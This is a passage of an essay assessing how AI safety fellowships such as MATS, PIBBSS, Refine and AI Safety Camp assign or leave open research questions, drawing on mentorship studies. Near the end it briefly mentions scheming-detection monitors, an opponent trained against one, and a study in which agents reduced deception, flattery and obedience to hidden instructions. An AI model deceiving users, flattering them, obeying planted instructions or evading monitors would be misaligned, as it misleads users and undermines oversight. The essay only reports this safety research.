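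The organizers commissioned an impact assessment from Arb Research, a firm whose directors had attended the camp. Arb's Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. After the camp, 21 of them published their first work on AI or AI safety, not counting camp projects and any work that followed from them. Thirteen already had research experience in AI or a related field, and the other eight had plausibly changed careers because of the camp.

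On this basis, the assessment estimated that 5 to 10 percent of participants become safety researchers because of the camp, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher. For comparison, a year of grant funding for someone learning to do safety research cost about $53,000. Neither figure is adjusted for how good the researchers are. It's also hard to know what the eight would have done without the camp, since everyone who applied was already interested in AI safety.

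Participants brainstormed their own questions at two of the three camps and got them from mentors at the third, but the assessment pools the results. Splitting them wouldn't have helped much, because eight people are too few to compare formats. Holton and Yagudin also surveyed participants from all the camps, including at least one with project leads. But they received only 24 responses and report them together, so the survey can't show whether the current format does better.

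### PIBBSS, with and without mentors

Shimi thought that MATS would probably not reach people from very different backgrounds but that PIBBSS might. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) runs a three-month summer fellowship that pairs AI safety researchers with people from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy. Most of the fellows have a PhD or are close to one.

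Most PIBBSS fellows develop their research questions with a mentor, and the fellow's expertise has a large influence on what the project can be. In one case, the fellow did most to shape the project. The mentor said in 2023 that the fellow had turned the mentor's "general excitement" about the overlap between neuroscience and interpretability into several promising ideas, then selected one and carried it out.

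A handful of fellows in the 2023 fellowship also pursued their own research without a mentor. Nora and Dusan (2024), who ran the program, allowed this only when they were excited about the direction and had enough evidence that the fellow could work independently. They concluded that it "essentially worked well" and could ease the field's shortage of mentors. They don't report these fellows' results separately from those of the rest of the 18-person cohort. Their judgment is still encouraging, because these fellows did what Refine asked of its participants, except that they didn't have to develop a radically new agenda.

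Like everyone else, the unmentored fellows still had research retreats, occasional meetings with the organizers and a shared office in Prague for the second half of the program. All fellows also wrote three reports, at the start, middle and end, on their goal, their plan, how the work would help, how it might fail and what they had done so far.

Nora and Dusan introduced the reports to fix a problem from the year before. In 2022, PIBBSS judged that at least 6 to 10 of its 20 fellows had made interesting progress, but too little of it was written up during the program. The organizers suspected that academic incentives had led fellows to aim for papers when a forum post would have shared their ideas sooner. Fellows with little research experience struggled more and would have benefited from more structure.

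The organizers were considerably more excited about the 2023 research, and they partly credited the reports. But the 2023 fellows also had about three more years of research experience on average, which could explain much of the improvement. Which explanation is right matters to other fellowships because any program can ask fellows for three reports, but few can fill a cohort with postdocs.

PIBBSS reports that in 2024, six of eight mentors rated the outcomes at least 7 out of 10, and eight of nine said they were pretty or somewhat likely to want to mentor again. These ratings are evidence that mentors like working with experienced outsiders, but they can't be credited to fellows' ideas because PIBBSS doesn't say who chose that year's projects. The project descriptions give mixed evidence about who chose. Aron Vallinder's study of how cooperation evolves among language models fitted research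 he was already doing. Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematics professor at the University of Toronto, contributed to singular learning theory, an existing approach to understanding how models learn.

### Two years to find a question

The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University from 2005 to 2024, gave people far longer. Its Research Scholars Programme paid early-career researchers a salary for two years while they worked out what was worth doing. Scholars could study AI safety, pandemics, moral philosophy or anything else that might affect humanity's long-term future, so this evidence comes from a broader programme than an AI safety fellowship.

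Owen Cotton-Barratt, the director, explained the idea in Times Higher Education's *Oxford career oasis gives scholars time to escape tunnel vision* (2021). He and his colleagues had noticed that very few of the institute's own academics had come to their topics directly. He argued that universities tend to steer young researchers toward problems that already have grants, supervisors and interested colleagues, and that someone who takes up an important but neglected problem may wait a long time for recognition. He admitted that two years was a "relatively extreme version" of the idea. One reader of the article was "not convinced" that sitting around dreaming for two years would accomplish much.

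The Future of Humanity Institute's *Research Scholars Programme*, a guide for applicants, says that scholars kept most of their time for their own projects but had a good deal of optional structure. Four times a year, they could spend six weeks on a research project under a supervisor. They met a personal adviser every two weeks and reviewed their work each quarter with an advisory board they had chosen themselves. In the second year, they took on a three- to six-month project meant to produce something useful.

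Applicants had to list questions they were curious about and describe two projects they could pursue, but those accepted were free to work on something else. The institute advised people who already had a clear long-term topic to consider a PhD instead, and discouraged those who wanted detailed management from applying. It accepted 9 of about 150 applicants for the first cohort and 10 of about 250 for the second.

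Even participants selected this carefully could find the freedom hard. The Future of Humanity Institute's *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like* includes accounts from about 11 of the first 19 scholars. One said the best thing about the programme was "the near-total freedom," but several others had struggled with the lack of structure or guidance.

One scholar had expected to cope because they had written a mathematics thesis with barely any supervision. But their thesis supervisor had pointed out the theorem to aim for, and anyone could check whether a proof was valid. At Oxford, the scholar could use any method from any discipline and often couldn't tell whether a paper was good or whether progress was too slow. Having two years doesn't solve this problem, because someone who gets no reliable feedback on their choices can spend the second year repeating the mistakes of the first.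 The supervised six-week projects may therefore have been as valuable as the free time.

Some of the scholars' work was impressive. Several co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), an influential paper on how a trained model could come to pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on. Others contributed to a *Science* paper on measures against COVID-19. But the institute picked these highlights itself, and scholars wrote many of the papers with more experienced colleagues, so it isn't clear how often the scholars came up with the original question.

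The Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* lists the plans of eight of the first ten scholars to leave. Three had jobs at the institute, including one on its AI safety team and one managing the scholars program. Ozzie Gooen had a $200,000 grant to run his own research organization. Carina Prunkl, who had arrived with a PhD in the philosophy of physics, was moving to a postdoctoral fellowship in AI ethics. She told Times Higher Education that it's hard to change focus after a PhD and that the program had given her the freedom to do so. That freedom is a benefit, though people chosen from the top 6 percent of applicants would probably have found good jobs anyway.

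The program was also expensive. In May 2020, the funder Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.6 million in grants to hire future scholars (*Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme*). The institute planned to take eight in its next round. If the money was for those eight, it came to about $200,000 each.

### Comparing the programs

| Program | Who brought ideas | Time | Feedback on ideas | Reported results |
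|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refine | Five people, each still weak on at least one important trait | 3 months, full-time | Shimi and the group | No radically new agendas, two people pursuing their own bets |
| AI Safety Camp, first five camps | Participants, in groups | About 100 hours | Occasional mentors | Enthusiastic participants, some poorly matched teams |
| AI Safety Camp since 2023 | Leads with some research experience | About 3 months, part-time | Organizers' comments before teams form | 14 teams in 2023, most still working at the end |
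| PIBBSS 2023, unmentored fellows | A handful who met a high bar | 3 months | Organizers, retreats and three reports | "Essentially worked well" |
| Research Scholars Programme | 4 to 6 percent of applicants | 2 years | Advisers and optional supervisors | Some notable papers, varied careers |

The last three programs each had some protection against a badly chosen question. AI Safety Camp's organizers comment on a lead's idea before anyone else commits to it. PIBBSS allowed fellows to work without a mentor only if they had shown they could. Research scholars had time to recover from a false start. Refine's participants had only three months, no proposal review before they arrived and, by Shimi's account, too little early help in understanding the field. Refine was therefore a test, under fairly unfavorable conditions, of whether newcomers can invent an agenda.

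The programs' results may differ less than they appear to, because the organizers chose their own standards. Shimi was looking for radically different agendas and counted none among Refine's five participants. At PIBBSS, the standard was interesting progress on promising research, which at least 6 to 10 out of 20 met. If the two Refine participants pursuing their own bets made interesting progress, Refine's rate by that standard would be 40 percent, in the middle of PIBBSS's range of 30 to 50 percent.

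These cases show that some people can do worthwhile research on their own questions, at least with careful selection or a lot of support. They can't show how often this works, or whether the same people would have done better with a mentor's question. The PIBBSS organizers let people work alone because they expected them to succeed, so their success is weak evidence of what would happen if a program gave every fellow the same freedom.

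Programs moved away from open-ended formats over these years. Refine closed, AI Safety Camp stopped asking every participant for ideas, and someone who attended MATS's 2021–22 pilot remembered it as more open-ended than the later program, which focused on apprenticeship. Shimi closed Refine because he had other research he preferred to do, and the camp's organizers changed their format to make teams easier to form. Neither gave the poor quality of newcomers' questions as the main reason.

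## Does following a mentor's agenda limit later independence or the field's range of ideas?

Programs have moved toward apprenticeship, so more newcomers now start out on a mentor's agenda. This could hold a fellow back if she never learns to leave it, though that worry looks fairly weak for a program that lasts three months. It could also narrow the field if hundreds of people learn to see AI safety the way a few dozen mentors do. This worry is more serious, but it depends more on which mentors a program picks than on how much choice those mentors give their fellows.

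Nobody seems to have followed safety fellows long enough to learn whether an assigned question makes them less independent years later. The closest evidence is about scientists and their PhD supervisors.

### Scientists who left their mentors' topics

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, traced 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics from 1960 to 2017. They mainly wanted to know whether great mentors improve their protégés or just attract good ones. They compared mentors who won a scientific prize with mentors who didn't but whose records had matched theirs on 11 measures, such as citations and productivity, until the prize. After adjusting for other factors, they found that prizewinners' protégés who had graduated before the prize were about twice as likely to win prizes themselves as the matched mentors'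 protégés.

The same statistical models included two measures of independence: how much a protégé's topics differed from the mentor's, and what share of the protégé's papers the mentor had coauthored. The table shows how much the log odds of each kind of success change when a measure rises by one unit.

| Outcome for the protégé | Different topics from the mentor | Share of papers with the mentor |
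|---|---|---|
| Wins a scientific prize | +1.84 | −2.77 |
| Joins the US National Academy of Sciences | +3.00 | −2.92 |
| Does both and is in the top 25% for citations | +2.82 | −6.65 |

Protégés did better if they worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote little with them. Ma and colleagues calculate that going from no joint papers to only joint papers lowers the log odds of winning a prize by 1.5, dividing the odds by about 4.5. The coefficient in the table implies an even larger drop.

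The careful matching doesn't help much with this result, though, because Ma and colleagues matched mentors with similar mentors but didn't match protégés who left a topic with equally able protégés who stayed. Suppose 30 percent of protégés are unusually able, and seven in ten of them leave their mentor's topics, compared with three in ten of the rest. Suppose also that able protégés win a prize 10 percent of the time and the others 2 percent, whatever they work on. Then 6 percent of the leavers win prizes, compared with only 3.2 percent of the stayers. Leaving appears to nearly double the chance of a prize, even though it has no effect in this example.

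Success could also lead to independence from a mentor, rather than result from it. A scientist who gets her own lab at 35 will write many papers without her mentor and probably move into new topics, while someone who quits research at 32 may have written nearly all her papers with her mentor.

Another result suggests that the first few papers may be a poor measure of training. For about ten years after graduation, protégés of mentors who never won a prize had better records than protégés of prizewinners, averaging 37 citations a year against 28, but after that the prizewinners' protégés did better.

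### Computer scientists who stopped working with their advisers

Ariel Rosenfeld's department chair once reprimanded him for publishing with his doctoral adviser after he had started a tenure-track job. Rosenfeld could find no research on whether this harms a career, so he and Maksimov studied the question in *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (2022). They sorted 3,401 computer scientists by how often they wrote papers with their advisers in the years after graduation. All of them had published for at least five years after their PhD, and 993 had done so for at least ten. The h-index in the table is the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each.

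| Joint papers after the PhD | Share of the 3,401 | h-index after 5 years | Citations after 5 years | h-index after 10 years | Citations after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped almost at once | 57% | 24 | 2,311 | 38 | 4,520 |
| Tapered off over about 5 years | 34% | 22 | 1,924 | 36 | 3,682 |
| Continued at a high rate | 9% | 20 | 1,622 | 32 | 2,541 |

The people who stopped at once did significantly better on both measures than the other two groups. The difference between those other groups could be due to chance, especially after ten years, when only 30 people remained in the last group. Careers in that group were also about 10 percent shorter.

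Rosenfeld and Maksimov conclude that young computer scientists should stop working with their advisers as soon as possible. I think that goes too far, because the groups they compare differed before graduation. Those who stopped at once had written 49 percent of their PhD papers with their advisers, compared with 61 and 69 percent in the other groups. They also published more during the PhD than those who tapered off (4.1 papers against 3.5). Rosenfeld and Maksimov treat these two groups as equally promising because their advisers were about equally successful, but the students' own records suggest they were not.

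The last group published almost as much during their PhDs (3.95 papers) and had slightly more successful advisers, so they didn't obviously start out weaker. But they wrote only about 1.2 of those papers without their advisers, compared with about 2.1 for the people who stopped at once. Perhaps working alone taught those people something, or perhaps they could already work independently.

There are exceptions. Zhu Han, one of the most cited researchers in the world, has written almost 50 papers with his adviser. Coauthorship is also only a rough measure of following an adviser's agenda, since a researcher can stop writing with her adviser and still spend the next decade on the adviser's research questions.

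### Evidence that following helps

Other research suggests the opposite. In *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists’ Early-Career Performance*, Ding, Liu and colleagues studied 11,289 biomedical scientists who trained in American labs and later ran their own. Those whose research overlapped more with their adviser's won more government grants, published more and received more citations in their first ten years. Their work was no less disruptive, meaning no less likely to displace earlier research. After further tests, Ding and colleagues attributed these advantages to tacit knowledge, the skills people learn by working alongside an expert and can't easily write down. In another version of the study, with 15,271 scientists, Ding and colleagues found only weak evidence of greater scientific impact, and less benefit from overlap when the adviser had high status.

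Selection could also explain this result, because everyone in the sample already had a faculty job. If hiring committees are suspicious of people whose work resembles their advisers', the ones they do hire will be unusually good, which will make following an adviser's agenda look better than it is.

*The impact of research independence on PhD students' careers*, by Patsali, Pezzoni and Visentin, compares the thesis abstracts of 46,774 science and engineering students in France with their supervisors' papers. When a thesis was one standard deviation closer to the supervisor's work, the student was 2.1 percentage points less likely to get an academic job. But among those who did get one, the students who had stayed closer received more citations. In the published version, *Research independence* (2024), the more independent students who entered academia later wrote more articles. So whether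 independence appears to help a student's career depends on whether one counts jobs, articles or citations.

Fellows may do best to follow their mentor's agenda only in part. In *Exaptation*, Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024) analyzed half a million mentorship records in chemistry, neuroscience and physics and found that scientists who diverged moderately from their mentors had the most impact. Most of the top fifth by citations combined their mentor's topics with new ones. They were less likely than other scientists to stay entirely within the mentor's topics, and also slightly less likely to abandon them all. When they took up a mentor's topic, it tended to be one the mentor hadn't dominated. A fellow who starts from her mentor's code and asks a question the mentor has neglected is doing roughly this, though the study covers whole careers and has the same selection problems as the other studies.

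### Autonomy during the PhD

These studies mostly measure what scientists worked on or whom they worked with, not who made the decisions. *Sustainable development of science and scientists* (Shibayama, 2019) comes closer to measuring who decided, using a sample of 162 professors and 791 PhD students in Japanese life science labs. Students with more autonomy performed worse in the short term and better in the long term. Supervisors lose output in the short term and generally gain nothing from students' better long-term performance, so they have a reason to give less autonomy than would be best for their students.

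Selection by ability is a less convincing explanation here, because if professors had simply given autonomy to their most able students, those students should also have done better early on. But professors may also give autonomy to patient, ambitious students who want an academic career and will accept a slow start, and those students might have done well later in any lab.

Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama (2021), in *Early career training and development of academic independence*, surveyed 188 Japanese life scientists who had earned PhDs between 1995 and 2011 and were supervising students of their own. Some recalled having major responsibility during the PhD for setting a project's subject, forming hypotheses and writing. They were 37 percent more likely to have reached associate professor than those who recalled no such responsibility, and 8 percent more likely to have become full professors.

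Responsibility of this kind didn't predict whether their recent papers were original, though. Those who had worked on unconventional topics during the PhD were 67 percent more likely to write original papers. A supervisor can assign an unconventional topic, so a fellow who takes on a mentor's unusual question may get better practice at original work than one who proposes the obvious next experiment.

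The survey was limited to people who were still academics, which excluded well over half of the graduates identified at the start. Successful professors may also remember having been more in charge than they were. Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama did adjust for papers published before the PhD, which did not change the result on promotion.

### A PhD lasts much longer

The median PhD in the computer science data took four years, and a twelve-week fellowship is about 6 percent as long. A fellow who communicates with her mentor for two hours a week gets only about 20 hours in a ten-week program, which isn't much time to absorb someone's view of the field. She may also have done years of research under other people.

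Even people who spend years on a supervisor's topic usually move on. Only 14 percent of the Japanese scientists continued their thesis project in their first postdoctoral job, although those who had worked on unusual topics tended to keep choosing them. Dependence on a mentor also hurts people more in academia than in many safety jobs. Ma and colleagues suspect that papers written with a mentor can make a scientist seem to lack ideas of her own, which would matter to a committee that awards professorships but much less to a company hiring for an existing team.

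The comparison with a PhD is fairer when a fellow stays with the mentor. Someone who spends three months on a mentor's question, a year on an extension in the same area and then two years on the mentor's team has had something close to a doctorate under one person. I'd worry much more about that person's independence, mainly because of the later years.

A fellow's interests can also differ from the field's. In *A genealogical approach to academic success*, Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020) studied more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and nearby fields, measuring success by how many PhD students each later supervised. Scientists who had several supervisors did better than those who had one. Those whose supervisors came from different specialties were more likely to supervise many students, but also more likely to supervise none. A cautious student might reasonably avoid that risk,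 even though a field that needs a few people to find something new should want some students to take it.

### Learning from mentors without deferring to them

In 2023, MATS responded to the criticism that programs expanding AI safety quickly might make the field's thinking worse, because fellows might defer to their mentors and leave important assumptions unexamined. MATS said it tells fellows to "download but don't defer," meaning they should learn how their mentor sees the problem without feeling obliged to agree.

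It also described several ways of encouraging disagreement. MATS invited seminar speakers with opposing views. Fellows spend far more time with each other than with mentors, and MATS mixed fellows from different streams in housing and discussion groups. It also pointed to the research plans fellows had to write and to several fellows who switched mentors when their interests diverged.

Most of these give fellows a chance to disagree, which they can ignore. Switching mentors is better evidence, because a fellow who leaves her mentor has not deferred, though others may keep their doubts to themselves until extension decisions are made.

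A commenter objected that MATS worried too much about deference. MATS had also said it wanted to avoid filling the field with naive opinions, and the commenter thought this conflicted with discouraging deference, because newcomers pick up naive opinions by learning from each other instead of from experienced people. The commenter argued that if the field is making any progress, some people in it must know more than beginners do, and beginners should learn from them and defer to them at first. The commenter wanted more mentors who were willing to teach.

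MATS largely agreed about mentors, and said it generally hadn't accepted fellows without one. It said that novices keep making the same basic mistakes if nobody learns what the experts think, but that the field gets stuck in its existing approaches if everybody learns it and stops there.

I think the commenter is right about facts and techniques, but less so about which problems matter, since experienced researchers disagree about that. The commenter's point also makes the time fellows spend together less reassuring, because they can question each other's assumptions but may know too little to notice which ones are doubtful.

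None of this requires fellows to choose their own questions. A fellow can run an assigned study well while thinking her mentor overrates its importance. Another can propose her own question and still accept all her mentor's assumptions, and she may well have been admitted to the stream because she shared them.

### The argument for more variety

Adam Shimi thought mentors' assumptions were harder to escape than MATS suggests. He explained the reasoning behind Refine in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). No existing approach seemed to him likely to solve alignment completely. He argued that answers to the hardest scientific questions have often come from many people working from different angles, each contributing part of the evidence, rather than from one genius. He therefore thought the field needed more "productive mistakes," failed approaches that teach people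 something.

He saw three obstacles. First, newcomers learned the field from established researchers and adopted their basic picture of the problem, which made it hard to even imagine a very different approach. He called MATS an "accelerated PhD" for this reason. Second, many people wrongly believed that they had to master advanced mathematics or read everything about alignment before they could contribute. Third, those who started alone got almost no feedback.

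His solution was a generalist mentor who could see the merits and flaws of almost any approach. This may be hard to achieve, because a generalist can also pass on assumptions, as Shimi may have done by centering Refine's discussions on his own favorite concepts.

However, his argument for variety doesn't depend on how Refine turned out. A simple model shows when variety is worthwhile. Suppose one agenda rests on an assumption that has a 50 percent chance of being true, and another rests on an unrelated assumption that has a 20 percent chance. Each fellow has a 10 percent chance of finding the key result if their agenda's assumption is true, and no chance if it's false.

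| Fellows on the first agenda | Fellows on the second agenda | Chance of at least one key result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 44% |
| 17 | 3 | 45% |
| 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 80 | 20 | 59% |

With 20 fellows, it hardly matters whether anyone works on the agenda less likely to succeed. With 100, the first agenda has so many people that moving 20 of them to the second barely hurts it and adds nine percentage points to the chance of success. If this is roughly right, variety matters more now that MATS takes 120 fellows at a time than it did when fellowships were small.

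The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out some good reasons to concentrate. Researchers on the same agenda share code and catch each other's mistakes, and some results need a large team. The model also assumes that the second agenda has a 20 percent chance of being right. Most unusual ideas have a much smaller chance, and a program that funded 20 of them for variety could easily get nothing. Shimi was also writing about conceptual research, where a basic picture of the problem probably shapes the work more than it does in an experiment on language models.

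### Choosing the mentors

A program that wants more variety can do more by changing its mentors than by letting fellows propose their own questions, because most of those questions would still fall within the mentors' areas. In winter 2023–24, 37 percent of the final talks at MATS involved mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a neural network step by step. MATS decided to cut back on it, and the next applicants had different mentors to choose from, so fellows didn't have to change their minds about what was worth studying.

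For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors applied to MATS. Between them they wanted 223 fellows, but MATS expected to take 80. Twelve advisers from safety nonprofits, AI companies, policy institutes and funders scored these mentors from 1 to 10, mostly in areas the advisers knew, and the median applicant got four reviews. MATS generally accepted anyone with an average of 7 or more. It then picked some applicants who scored between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, partly because it thought its advisers might be biased as a group. In neglected areas, it paid particular attention to the specialists' scores.

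| Track | Mentors who applied | Mentors accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |

Interpretability attracted the most mentor applicants and had the lowest acceptance rate. If MATS had accepted mentors at the same rate in every track, it would have taken about 11 in interpretability instead of 7. If the additional mentors had each taken as many fellows as the original 7 did, about nine more people would have spent the program on interpretability. Half of the advisers worked on some kind of interpretability themselves, so they don't seem to have simply favored their own subject. The number of places per mentor also matters, since interpretability had 18 percent of the mentors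 but 23 percent of the fellows.

MATS calls this system a "chain of trust." MATS selects advisers, who select mentors, who select fellows, who often select their own projects. MATS, the advisers and the mentors have therefore all narrowed the options before a fellow chooses. MATS planned to use nearly the same process for summer 2025, when 115 prospective mentors applied.

One weakness is that most of the advisers are established figures, and several, including Neel Nanda, Lee Sharkey and Ethan Perez, mentor at MATS. The advisers had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS didn't count their ratings of themselves. But a panel like this will probably recognize good work more easily in a familiar agenda than in a new one. Only one of the twelve worked on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what it means to pursue goals, which is closer to the conceptual research that Shimi wanted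 more of.

At first MATS kept the advisers' names private so that they could be frank. After a reader complained that outsiders couldn't judge the system from statistics about the panel, MATS named ten of the twelve. For summer 2025 it added five more, including Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had been one of five participants in Refine, a program designed to avoid apprenticeship. He now helps choose the mentors for MATS, the largest apprenticeship program.

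### Fellows who join the host

Hiring can extend a mentor's influence well beyond the fellowship. Over 40 percent of fellows in one early cohort of the Anthropic Fellows Program later joined Anthropic.

This could mean that the training works. Anthropic's researchers had watched these people work full-time for months, which is much better evidence of ability than an interview, and decided they were good enough to hire. Most new researchers want a job at the end, and someone a safety team has trained on its own methods can start contributing there straight away. She may also have more computing power and better colleagues there than anywhere else, which would let her pursue questions she couldn't have pursued on her own.

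It could also mean that agendas are becoming more concentrated. The company's researchers pitch the projects, fellows work on them, and many of the most successful fellows then take jobs alongside those researchers. Some of them might otherwise have started a new agenda at a university or nonprofit, or studied problems that an AI company has little reason to look into. Those who become mentors may in turn be less likely to let their own fellows choose the question. In the Japanese survey, supervisors who had held major responsibility for choosing the subject of their own PhD research were 27 percent more likely to give their students the same responsibility.

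The hiring figure fits both readings, and both may be true. We would need to know what the hires worked on a few years later, and what they would have done otherwise, to tell them apart. If most of them had moved on to their own questions, I wouldn't be very concerned that they were doing so at Anthropic.

Fellows can later become mentors who set the research direction for others. By 2023, at least three MATS alumni had started research teams or organizations, so working under a mentor hadn't stopped them from setting their own direction. One of those organizations, Apollo Research, now assigns the project direction to its own MATS fellows.

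## Which fellows and which kinds of research suit each arrangement?

How much choice suits a fellow depends mostly on how much research she has already led. The founders of Apollo Research no longer need anyone to set their research direction, but many of the fellows they now supervise probably do. The kind of research and the program's purpose also matter, and AI agents that can run experiments by themselves are starting to change how much choice fellows should have.

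### Experience

David Lindner, a Google DeepMind researcher, ran a 2024 MATS stream on detecting and containing models that scheme. He asked most fellows to pick from his list of concrete projects, but fellows who had already led machine learning research could propose their own. In MATS's *AI Oversight + Control*, he said that fellows who pick from the list can start experimenting earlier and usually get better results, though he gave no figures.

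Ethan Perez set a similar threshold in the same year's Anthropic stream. In his projects, people learned to execute a well-scoped idea as a first step into research, and he said he might be more flexible with anyone who had led at least two machine learning projects. Erik Jenner, then a PhD student at Berkeley, let any fellow pitch but warned that he would have a high bar. That bar probably excludes most of the people Lindner's rule would, while leaving a chance for a newcomer with one very good idea.

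Lindner and Perez both asked about projects led rather than years worked. By that measure, an engineer with a decade in industry may count as a beginner even when a fourth-year PhD student does not. The measure makes sense because someone who has led a project has usually seen how her own choices turned out.

A ready-made question also saves less time for an experienced fellow. The earlier estimate of six days saved assumed that a fellow needs three days to check an idea and that one in three survives. Suppose an experienced fellow needs two days and half of her ideas survive. She will find a workable question in four days on average, compared with three for a mentor's project. A mentor would have little reason to overrule her to save one day.

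In 2026, MATS mentors rarely make a fellow's freedom to choose a question depend so openly on her record. More often, they use experience to decide whom to admit. Mentors in the strictest Google DeepMind stream look for a background in technical research but still limit every fellow to their list. Fellows in that stream work in small teams, so they couldn't each pursue a separate question.

GovAI, a London organization that studies how to govern AI, lets every fellow on its research track choose a topic. *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* says that fellows explore the field for two weeks and then settle on a proposal with their supervisor's input. GovAI can offer this partly because it selects for judgment, including good intuitions about which research directions are feasible. MATS does something similar with its Residency, whose Bridge track is for people who have research expertise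 in a neighboring field and want to redirect it toward AI safety. MATS discourages people who are new to research from applying.

### What a fellow gives up by choosing

The six MATS streams that assign the question outright all run experiments or build software and datasets, and none does theory or policy work. Their mentors often have something a fellow couldn't bring, such as Asymmetric Security's non-public data from real cyber incidents.

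Apollo's monitoring stream for winter 2027 depends even more on existing work. The team is already training a monitor to catch scheming. It plans to train an opponent next, then have fellows help train the two against each other. A fellow who proposed an unrelated question would have to work without the team's datasets and models.

She wouldn't necessarily lose computing power. MATS's computing budget for winter 2027 is up to $16,000 a month for technical tracks and half that for the others. Teammates are harder to replace. Lindner preferred several equal contributors on each project because this makes experiments much faster and lets fellows learn from each other. Perez's projects had two to four full-time researchers, so at least half of them had to work on a question that wasn't solely theirs.

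Theory is different because stating the question precisely is often much of the work. Once a mentor knows which theorem is true and worth proving, there is little left to assign. For this reason, MATS lists independence as essential for its theory track, and it expects many theory fellows to continue refining their results after the program. One London mentor, who looks for ways to explain why mathematical statements are true without a full proof, discusses a few problems with each fellow and allows time to try them all. The mentor expects the fellow to be working almost entirely on one problem by the third week.

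A fellow can be very good at proofs and still need help choosing what to prove. A mentor who studies when people can justifiably trust AI systems warned that a strong mathematician with no background in philosophy might struggle to tell which assumptions and theorems are useful or interesting. Shaping the question with a mentor would suit that person better than choosing it alone.

In policy research, a question's value depends heavily on who will use the answer and when. Stephen Casper says that project selection in his stream will depend above all on a clear and good account of how the work would have an impact. A newcomer with a technical background may not be able to give one. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and heard that many technically strong candidates don't understand how government works, and that people can't learn political timing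 from reading alone. Such a fellow would do well to take a question from someone who knows the institutions, but a fellow who used to be an official might know them better than her mentor.

The research subject matters less than what the mentor can provide. Peter Henderson's stream is in the policy track, but its work involves a lot of engineering. He chooses projects much as the Anthropic stream does, using pitches and a trial week.

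Biosecurity mentors vary widely in how much choice they give fellows. Evan Fields chooses the project himself, partly to meet his team's needs. Byron Cohen gives his fellow wide latitude, and says his strengths are strategic direction, epidemiology and US research policy rather than engineering. His fellow will have to drive the technical work whichever project she chooses, so she loses little by choosing her own. Another biosecurity mentor, who models the value of measures against pandemics, expects the fellow to work closely with a postdoc or PhD student from his group. That help is probably most useful on a project close to the group's existing work, which is a good reason to choose one from his list of projects.

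### What the program is for

Assigned questions suit a team hiring for its existing work, because the team can learn a lot by watching fellows do that work. It will learn less about whether they can work without supervision. Employers told MATS that three months is often too short to tell whether someone who does good work with a mentor close by could also do it alone.

Some employers suggested four-week work trials, which would let them screen four to five times as many people but produce less research. Others wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow's taste, speed, communication and independence. A mentor who chose the question and approved every change could judge speed well but would have little evidence about independence. A team hiring future research leads should therefore leave at least one important choice to the fellow, even if the project suffers a little.

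Programs that mainly want papers have the strongest reason to offer a menu of projects, because mentors can leave out those that are unlikely to finish in time. But mentors may also leave out important questions whose answers are hard to publish.

The reasoning behind MATS's founding track suggests that founders don't need the most freedom. MATS believes that AI safety has more promising ideas than people able to turn them into organizations, and it points applicants to several published lists of ideas. If MATS is right, a founder can start with somebody else's idea. She still has to want to spend years on it, so letting her compare options for a week or two makes more sense than assigning her one. People who want to lead research need more practice at choosing, because setting an agenda will be their job.

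Demand for research leads may be growing. MATS distinguishes "iterators," who run experiments quickly on an existing agenda, from "connectors," who create new research paradigms. Employers in late 2025 mostly wanted iterators, but a majority of the technical organizations MATS interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily experimental work. MATS told a reader that it hadn't formally checked how well its similar report from 2024 had held up.

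### What AI research agents change

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten kinds of misbehavior to reduce, including deceiving users, flattering them, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each kind in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, looked at the scores and tried again. Chen and colleagues didn't let the agents copy behavior from a stronger model, and they threw out methods that significantly damaged the small model's general abilities.

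For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat it. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers earned $150.

In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while six researchers' methods closed an average of 20 percent. But averages understate how well the best researchers did. The agents' best method was only about 20 percent better than the best human one. The setup also favored the agents, which tried roughly 150 methods for each problem and learned from every score, while the researchers got one attempt and couldn't revise it.

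Another test in the study is more relevant to fellowships. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and both sets did about equally well. A "direction" in this study was a training method. People had already chosen the area and the question, which was how to reduce a particular failure as measured by particular benchmarks. The agents chose the method and the next experiment, which mentors already leave largely to fellows even when the question is assigned. The result therefore doesn't show that agents, or fellows who use them, can do without a mentor's direction.

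The agents could do this because each attempt trained for half an hour and was scored soon afterwards. A fellow can't use a benchmark to decide whether companies should rely on their models' written reasoning, or to identify a failure nobody has noticed yet. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automating such research could convince people that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent tries to deceive them.

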